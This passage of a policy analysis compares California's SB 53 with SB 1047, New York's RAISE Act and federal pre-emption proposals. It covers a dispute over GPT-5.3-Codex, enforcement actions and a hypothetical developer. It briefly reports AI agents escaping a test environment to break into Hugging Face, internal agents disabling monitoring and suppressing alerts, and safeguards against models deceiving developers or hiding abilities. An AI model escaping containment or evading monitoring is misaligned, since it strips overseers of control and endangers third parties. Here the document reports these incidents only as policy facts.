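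It can be hard to tell whether a revision changes a threshold. ConductAtlas, a site that tracks company policies, reports that Anthropic later reworded CB-2 in version 3.3. The old wording referred to significant help for threat actors such as "moderately resourced expert-backed teams". The new wording refers to a model that could in effect replace world-leading specialists throughout the development of a new biological or chemical weapon. Anthropic calls this a clarification.

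On a plain reading the bar looks higher, because a model can help a team a great deal without replacing its best scientist. *CB Threat Models*, a third-party summary of Anthropic's threat models, gives some support to the company's view. It interprets the old wording as already requiring the ability of a world-leading expert or top research team. The same disagreement could arise over an SB 53 framework, because a developer must publish a justification only for a "material" change. The developer would first decide whether a change was material, and the public might never learn that the question had come up.

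### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

In February 2026 the Midas Project, an AI watchdog group, publicly accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports the accusation but does not mention a formal complaint to the state. Steptoe's *California is instituting new compliance obligations* explains that private parties cannot sue under SB 53 except in whistleblower cases, so with or without a complaint, a penalty would have required the Attorney General to act.

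GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model OpenAI rated "High" for cybersecurity under its Preparedness Framework. According to Nolan, the framework required models at that level to have special safeguards against misaligned behaviour, such as deceiving their developers, sabotaging safety research or hiding their abilities. The Midas Project said OpenAI did not appear to have put these safeguards in place before releasing the model.

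OpenAI replied that the group had misread the rule. The company had written in the safety report published with the model that it needed the extra safeguards only when high cyber capability occurred "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for extended periods. It believed GPT-5.3-Codex lacked this autonomy. OpenAI also conceded that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and said the safety report was meant to clarify it.

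Nathan Calvin had worked on SB 1047 and was by then general counsel at Encode, which co-sponsored SB 53. He replied that the wording did not look ambiguous to him, and he thought OpenAI should have followed its plan or updated it before the release. The Midas Project added that even if the rule was unclear, it should have been clarified before the release of a model it might apply to.

OpenAI's reading also depended on its claim that the new model had not reached the relevant level of long-range autonomy, which was difficult to prove. The company had no definitive test for this, so it relied on proxy tests and the judgement of internal experts, including its Safety Advisory Group. The Midas Project pointed out that an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model had already topped benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously. That is a reasonable ground for doubt, but it does not prove that the new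 model had reached the level OpenAI had in mind, especially as there was no agreed way to measure it.

The critics seem to have the better argument about the wording. A rule does little to constrain a company that wrote it, finds it ambiguous and adopts the more convenient reading on the day of release. But a court would have had to decide first whether the Preparedness Framework was OpenAI's SB 53 framework at the time, and then whether the explanation in the safety report was a fair interpretation or an unannounced change. OpenAI said it was confident it complied with the law. The Attorney General's office told Nolan it was committed to enforcing the state's AI laws, but would neither confirm nor deny an investigation. There is no public sign that the office ruled on the accusation or brought a case over it.

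The framework OpenAI published in May, which it has designated for SB 53, makes a repeat of this dispute less likely. It has separate tiers for cyberattacks and loss of control, and it omits the rule that caused the dispute, which required a model at a given cyber tier to have safeguards against misalignment. A critic could still try to rely on the older framework, because OpenAI states that the two together describe its practices.

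### Enforcement to date

No lawsuit or penalty under SB 53 had been publicly reported by 17 November 2026. The office of California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, was building its own expertise through an AI oversight programme, according to Mediafax's *California înființează un departament de supraveghere a inteligenței artificiale*, which cites a Reuters interview. In September, Bonta said his team was "looking very closely" at OpenAI and Anthropic (Cheng, 2026, *Rob Bonta*).

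Bonta's first major case against a frontier developer over the safety of its testing came on 16 November, when he sued OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court. In July, experimental OpenAI agents had escaped from a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* reports the state's account that about 700 agents took part over two and a half days. Bonta called it one of "80 known incidents". These were cases in which OpenAI had reported losing control of agents during testing, not confirmed cyberattacks.

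The state has reportedly brought two claims, for public nuisance and breaches of the Unfair Competition Law, which bans unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. A breach of SB 53 might count as an unlawful practice, but no press account mentions such a breach. The state is seeking penalties of $2,500 per violation from each defendant, far below SB 53's maximum of $1 million. If a court counted one violation per incident for each of the two named OpenAI entities, the total would be $400,000. It could be much larger if the court counted misleading statements separately.

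Bonta also wants court orders and the surrender of any profits from the alleged misconduct. This may explain his choice of law, since under SB 53 he could not get a court order in a case like this or a penalty for careless testing in itself. OpenAI's framework would also have been an awkward basis for the case, because it covers in-house use only "in some cases", for risks from models getting around oversight.

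According to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026), Bonta's office said the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI had tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment. The state also argues that the potential harm from unsafe testing outweighs its social value. Both arguments resemble those made in a negligence case, because they challenge whether OpenAI was careful enough and do not depend on what it had promised in a framework.

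Part of the complaint overlaps with what SB 53 covers. It cites OpenAI's October report that agents working inside the company could disable monitoring and suppress its alerts, according to Broadband Breakfast's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). It is unclear whether these events amounted to the kind of deception that developers must report even when nobody is hurt, or whether OpenAI reported them to the Office of Emergency Services.

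OpenAI spokesman Drew Pusateri said the lawsuit appeared to single out the company for a problem that every major AI laboratory had identified. He said OpenAI had published technical and independent reports on the attack and strengthened its safeguards. No court has yet ruled on the claims.

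## The same model under each text, and the case for and against the change

Suppose a company with $2 billion in annual revenue has trained a model using 3 × 10^26 operations and $200 million of compute. Its tests show that the model gives people with no training in biology expert-level help in making a known pathogen. The company's capability threshold for biological weapons covers only help to experts, and experts learn little from the model. The company therefore classes the model as below the threshold and plans to release it without extra safeguards. Its competitors' thresholds cover help to novices, so they would have added safeguards at this point.

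All four texts would cover this company. Its training run used more than 10^26 operations and cost more than the $100 million threshold in SB 1047 and the RAISE Act as passed. Its revenue is above the $500 million threshold in SB 53 and the amended RAISE Act. The table treats each text as if it were in force.

| Text | May the company release? | What must it publish? | Who can object, and on what ground? | Maximum penalty |
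|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 | Probably not without safeguards | A redacted protocol and a redacted audit report | The Attorney General, because the risk is unreasonable or the protocol falls short of reasonable care | $20 million, then $60 million, but only for harm or an imminent threat |
| SB 53 | Yes, if it follows its own framework | The framework, and a transparency report summarising its risk assessments | The Attorney General, because the company broke its framework, left out a required document or misled the public | $1 million per violation |
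| RAISE Act as passed | Unclear, because an attack may not be a "probable consequence" of release | A redacted protocol | The Attorney General, because the risk is unreasonable or the safeguards are inappropriate | $10 million, then $30 million |
| RAISE Act as amended | Yes, if it follows its own framework, files a disclosure statement and pays its fees | A detailed framework, and the same kind of transparency report | The Attorney General, on SB 53's grounds or because the framework lacks detail | $1 million, then $3 million |

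### How each case would go

Under SB 1047, the company's own test results would have been the Attorney General's best evidence. Its competitors' protocols would have been the next best, because the bill's enrolled text required courts to consider whether a developer's protocol was "inferior, comparable, or superior" to those of similar developers. The company could have replied that an ordinary person can find the same information in public sources, or that a novice would still fail at the laboratory work. If the court rejected those replies, the company would probably have had to filter the model's answers on biology, as its rivals did, and could then have released the model.

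The case is harder to predict under the RAISE Act as passed (New York Senate bill S6953-B). Because the attacker would be someone other than the developer, the bill would attribute the harm to the developer only if the attack was foreseeable as a "probable consequence" of its activities. The test results make an attack by a novice foreseeable, but hardly probable, since very few people want to start an epidemic. New York's Attorney General could easily show that better safeguards were available and still lose on this point.

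SB 53 would let the company release the model, even though the company's threshold omits a danger that the statute covers. In AGORA's copy of the law, catastrophic risk includes "expert-level assistance" with a biological weapon. The phrase describes the quality of the help without limiting who receives it, so expert-level help to a novice counts. The Attorney General could argue that a framework that leaves out help to novices is not a "compliant document". The company would answer that the law requires it to describe the thresholds it uses, and it has. The company would probably win, because the clause sets no standard for how good a threshold must be.

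The public might not learn the results of the novice trials. The transparency report has to summarise the assessments that the company made under its framework, so the results belong there if the trials were part of those assessments. If the company ran the trials as separate research, it could argue that the results don't belong in the report. It would then have to be careful about what else it published, because a statement that the model poses no catastrophic risk would be hard to defend as reasonable when the company had those results on file.

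SB 53 protects employees responsible for handling critical safety risks when they report a "specific and substantial danger" to the public from a catastrophic risk, even if the company has broken no rule. The amended RAISE Act has no such clause, as MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* notes, so an employee in New York would have to rely on the state's general whistleblower law.

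Otherwise the amended act leads to much the same result as SB 53. Under the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, the Attorney General could fault the company for not explaining in detail how it tests whether its model helps experts, but not for choosing to focus on experts.

### What the company could lose

SB 1047 based its main fine on the cost of the computing power used in training, here $200 million:

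- first violation: 0.10 × $200 million = $20 million
- later violation: 0.30 × $200 million = $60 million

For this company, the maximum penalties under SB 1047 would have equaled 1% of annual revenue for a first violation and 3% for a later one. The RAISE Act as passed would have allowed 0.5% and 1.5%, and its amended version allows 0.05% and 0.15%. SB 53 allows 0.05% for each violation. If a court found two violations and treated the second as a later one, the maximum total would be $80 million under SB 1047, $40 million under the RAISE Act as passed, $4 million under its amended version, and $2 million under SB 53.

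Without harm or an imminent threat to public safety, SB 1047's main fine would have been zero, but California can still fine a company under SB 53 for a missing document. The Attorney General might have argued that releasing this model was itself an imminent threat, but a court might have asked for evidence that somebody planned to use it.

For a company of this size, a court order delaying the new model would probably have mattered more than any of the fines. If the model was expected to bring in a quarter of the company's revenue, a three-month delay would have cost about $125 million in sales. Only SB 1047 and the RAISE Act as passed expressly allowed the Attorney General to ask for such an order.

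### Judging care before there are standards

Lofgren's main argument against SB 1047 was that there were no usable standards yet for testing these models, so nobody could say whether a developer had done enough. The technology industry now makes a similar argument about audits. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports that Matt Schruers, who heads the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), wants lawmakers to define first what an audit would measure and against which standards. He suggested drawing on bodies such as the International Organization for Standardization.

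Learned Hand's formula shows how much this matters in the invented case. A precaution is worth taking if the probability of the harm it prevents exceeds *B* / *L*, the precaution's cost divided by the size of the loss. Suppose filters would cost $5 million and prevent nearly every attack, and one expert puts the probability of an attack at 0.1% while another puts it at 2%.

| Precaution | Cost | Loss prevented | Break-even probability | Do the experts agree? |
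|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filters | $5 million | $1 billion | 0.5% | No |
| Filters | $5 million | $100 billion | 0.005% | Yes, both favour filters |
| Not releasing | $200 million in lost sales | $100 billion | 0.2% | No |

A court doesn't always need a reliable probability estimate. When the possible loss is enormous and the precaution is cheap, experts whose estimates differ by a factor of twenty can still agree on what a careful company would do. They may not agree when the precaution is to keep the model off the market, which also deprives users of its benefits. Lofgren's objection is therefore strong against a court deciding whether a company should release a model at all, but fairly weak against a court requiring filters that every competitor already uses.

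Weil and Arnold saw the same uncertainty as a reason to rely on liability, though mainly on lawsuits after an injury.

### Whether comparing competitors is circular

A duty of care that depends on what competitors do could become circular. Each company would look to the others to learn what is prudent, and a court would then treat their shared practices as evidence of prudence.

In the invented case, the competitors have already adopted the missing precaution, which shows that it is feasible and affordable. The company can hardly argue that nobody could have been expected to think about novices. If the competitors also counted only experts, the company's protocol would be "comparable" to theirs. That consideration would help it in court, even though the competitors' practice wouldn't show that leaving novices out is safe.

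Courts treat industry custom in the same lopsided way, as in *The T.J. Hooper*, and SB 1047's list of considerations allowed them to do so. The comparison with industry custom would have been circular only if judges had ignored the rest of the list. They might have done so, since most experts in the field work for the companies concerned.

### Whether disclosure lets standards form

The Working Group hoped that published frameworks would lead to an industry consensus, and Anthropic preferred disclosure to fixed technical rules. They argue that a state that picks a standard too early may pick a bad one, and that companies will learn faster if they can read one another's plans.

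The invented company would face some of this pressure. Its framework would show that it was the only developer to ignore novices, and its customers, insurers and staff could ask why. Several signatories of the Seoul commitments published nothing, and without a law the company might have done the same.

But nothing in SB 53 makes a consensus binding. A developer must describe how it incorporates standards and best practices, but it could say that it considered the usual practice on novices and rejected it. CDT's warning about "transparency-washing" applies, because the developer would have fully disclosed its weak threshold without changing anything.

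The first year of frameworks offers mixed evidence on whether companies' thresholds will converge. OpenAI and Google still define their lower biological thresholds differently. But the level Google added in April 2026 is closer to the scale of harm in SB 53, which suggests that a statutory definition can bring companies' thresholds closer together even when they don't have to adopt it. A year is too short to tell whether the thresholds will converge, and companies could also converge on lax ones.

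### Whether a developer gains by promising less

A hypothetical rival has trained a model identical to the invented company's. In its framework, the rival counts novices and promises safeguards, a repeat test every three months and an outside review. It adds the safeguards but misses one repeat test, which breaks its framework and exposes it to a penalty of up to $1 million under SB 53. The invented company has added no safeguards but faces no penalty, because it never promised any.

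The most serious defect in enforcing promises without a standard for judging them is that a company can promise too little without penalty. SB 1047 would also have penalised broken promises, but a company that promised too little would have done badly when its protocol was assessed for quality and compared with those of its rivals.

The fine alone explains little about how companies write their safety policies, since a company with $2 billion in revenue would not redesign its policy to avoid losing $1 million, or 0.05% of that revenue. It would worry more about the bad publicity and lawsuits that can follow a broken promise. Weak promises also hurt a company, because employees and large customers read these policies.

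OpenAI and Anthropic keep voluntary policies separate from their SB 53 frameworks, which is consistent with the theory that binding promises make companies cautious. This doesn't prove that SB 53 caused the separation, because both companies had such policies before the law existed and OpenAI wrote its new document partly for European rules. But a developer that wanted to limit its legal exposure under SB 53 would keep its more demanding promises in a voluntary document.

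### Negligence law alongside SB 53

SB 53 leaves ordinary negligence law fully in force, as do SB 1047 and both New York texts in nearly identical clauses. If a novice used the invented model to start an epidemic, the victims could sue the company even if it had followed its framework.

SB 53 would even help those victims. Their lawyers could show a jury the competitors' published frameworks as evidence of what other developers considered prudent. They could also demand the company's test results, which would show that it knew about the danger. SB 1047 would have made the comparison with competitors part of the Attorney General's case before release, whereas under SB 53 injured people can make it afterwards.

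A developer that promised more may be easier to sue. Under section 669 of California's Evidence Code, courts presume that a defendant was careless if it broke a statute, the breach caused an injury, and the statute was meant to prevent that kind of injury. Breaking a framework violates SB 53, so victims could try to use the presumption against the rival that missed its test, if they could link the missed test to their injuries. They could not use it against the invented company for keeping a weak promise. No court appears to have ruled on this use of SB 53.

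After a catastrophe, negligence plaintiffs would find it hard to prove causation or to collect more than the company owns. Businesses that only lost trade would probably recover nothing. In 2019 California's Supreme Court rejected such claims from businesses near a large gas leak.

A little-noticed provision of SB 1047 would have voided contract terms that shifted a developer's liability under the bill to its customers. SB 53 has no such rule, so a developer can try to make a business customer reimburse it for claims.

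The Attorney General can sue before anyone is harmed. If Bonta wins his November lawsuit against OpenAI, California will have a way to challenge careless testing without SB 1047, though judges would have to develop the standard case by case. SB 1047's four considerations and yearly state guidance were meant to reduce that work.

### SB 53 against the veto message

Newsom's main objection to SB 1047 was that it missed smaller, dangerous models. SB 53 does not resolve this, because it also selects models by computing power and adds a revenue threshold. If a start-up with $300 million in revenue had trained the invented model, SB 1047 would have applied in full, but SB 53 would impose only the lighter duties of a smaller developer and would not require a framework.

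SB 53 also applies regardless of whether a model is used in a high-risk setting, a flaw Newsom had criticized in SB 1047. But it places a smaller burden on the developer of a large but harmless model, which has to describe its approach and publish a report. SB 1047 would also have required a yearly audit and a signed statement to the Attorney General.

The law does best on evidence. Newsom had a report from his own experts by the time he signed it, and the state will collect more evidence through incident reports and confidential summaries of the risks from developers' internal use of their models. From January 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must publish an anonymised account of the incidents it has reviewed. This evidence is not quite the "trajectory analysis" Newsom had asked for, but gathering it is a reasonable way to get one.

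SB 53 gives companies more freedom to keep pace with the technology than SB 1047 would have, but it gives the state less. Developers can revise their own thresholds, while only the legislature can change the threshold that sets the law's scope.

Newsom warned that SB 1047 might give the public "a false sense of security", and the warning applies at least as well to SB 53. The invented company could publish a compliant framework and an accurate report, and many readers would take them as signs that the model was safe.

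SB 53 therefore addresses the veto mainly by requiring less of the same developers. The law firm Goodwin attributes the veto to concern that shutdown controls, safety testing and audits would hold back California's leading AI companies. Newsom's veto message does not single out those requirements, but Goodwin's explanation accounts for the differences between the two texts better than his does.

### The return of audits

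California and New York both dropped independent audits in 2025, but the audits came back within a year. Illinois included them in SB 315, its frontier safety law of July 2026. In September California followed with SB 813 and AB 1405, which concern the auditors. Utah may be next. Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator there, told the panel Keith covered that his colleagues were considering mandatory audits and were worried about companies choosing and paying their own auditors.

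An audit would help in the invented case only if the auditor could question the threshold, because the company would pass a check of whether it followed its own framework. An auditor who checked whether the framework was adequate would probably fail the company, but would then face the problem Schruers raised about standards.

The main federal proposal, the FRONTIER Act, would check both developers' compliance and the adequacy of their precautions. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Lori Trahan's office (July 2026), large developers would need a yearly compliance audit. "Very large" ones would also have to hire a federally licensed organisation to assess whether their precautions are acceptable, meaning good enough that the model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. This would bring back the outside judgement of adequacy in SB 1047, with a private assessor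 making it instead of a court.

The invented company would not face that judgement. The top tier starts at $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in AI-related spending over three years. The tier below, which requires a framework and an audit, starts at $1 billion in such spending, and this model accounts for only $200 million. A new Under Secretary of Commerce would set minimum requirements for frameworks. If the company was large enough to need a framework, those requirements could include counting novices. The Secretary of Commerce could also suspend any frontier model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, initially for 45 days.

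### Federal pre-emption

By early December 2026, Congress had passed no law displacing SB 53 or the RAISE Act. A federal statute could still override either one, and SB 53 expressly gives way to such a statute. In July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).

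The Trump administration then tried other methods. Its executive order of December 2025 set up a task force to sue states and withheld some federal broadband money from those with "onerous" AI laws. In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission sought comment on a policy statement under which conflicting state laws, such as Colorado's AI Act, would already be pre-empted. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports that Alan Butler, who runs the Electronic Privacy Information Center, replied that the president has no authority to "eliminate" state laws. An order alone cannot repeal a statute, but the threat of a lawsuit can still influence a legislature. Colorado replaced its act with a weaker one before any court had ruled on challenges from xAI and the Justice Department.

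Pressure also worked in Utah. Fiefia's HB 286 resembled SB 53. It used the same compute threshold and a $500 million revenue threshold, and it required public safety plans. In February the White House called the bill "unfixable" in a letter to the state senate's majority leader, and the bill died after clearing a House committee without dissent, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026).

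Proposals in Congress have become more favorable to the states. In June, Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, released a draft that would have blocked state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* reports that the draft, called the Great American AI Act, also covered incident reports, whistleblowers and independent verification. In December, Fiefia said of the freeze, "Three years is a lifetime in AI." More than 200 state lawmakers signed a letter opposing it.

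Trahan and Obernolte introduced the narrower FRONTIER Act on 23 July. It would bar states from imposing new substantive obligations on AI developers for transparency about catastrophic risk, outside audits and verification, or incident reporting. The July summary lists SB 53, the RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 as targets. The bill would leave generally applicable laws in place, which should include negligence law.

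That version could have displaced the disclosure laws that California and New York chose as the milder option, yet left courts free to judge developers' care after an injury. It might also have let a state impose a duty like SB 1047's, because a ban on unreasonably risky releases is not clearly a rule about transparency, audits or incidents. Developers would have argued that such a duty was too close to the federal verification system to survive.

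Supporters of a single national rule say that companies cannot follow fifty different ones. CCIA estimates that overriding state AI laws would benefit the federal budget by about $600 billion through 2035, but most of that is tax revenue from the faster AI adoption that CCIA assumes would follow. The argument against differing state rules is also weaker for frontier safety than for AI in general, because the 131 state AI laws that CCIA counted as enacted in 2025 cover all kinds of subjects, whereas New York copied most of California's frontier law.

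On 19 November Trahan published a revised summary under which the federal rules would be a floor, so more protective state laws would survive. She had not released the full text by the end of the month. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that she may go ahead without Obernolte, who had not agreed to the changes.

A floor would require somebody to decide which law is more protective, which could be difficult in a case like the invented company's. SB 53 requires the company to have a framework because of its revenue. The July version of the FRONTIER Act might not, because the company's spending is lower, but it would be stricter with the developers it did cover. A court could find SB 53 more protective for one company and less protective for another.

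Democrats won both houses of Congress in November, which improves the chances of a federal minimum standard rather than a freeze on state laws. The FRONTIER Act will lapse when the new Congress meets in January unless the current Congress passes it first. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) shows no action on the bill since its referral to two committees in July. Neither Fiefia nor Butler expected a comprehensive federal law within a year, and Trump would still have to sign any such law or Congress would have to override his veto.
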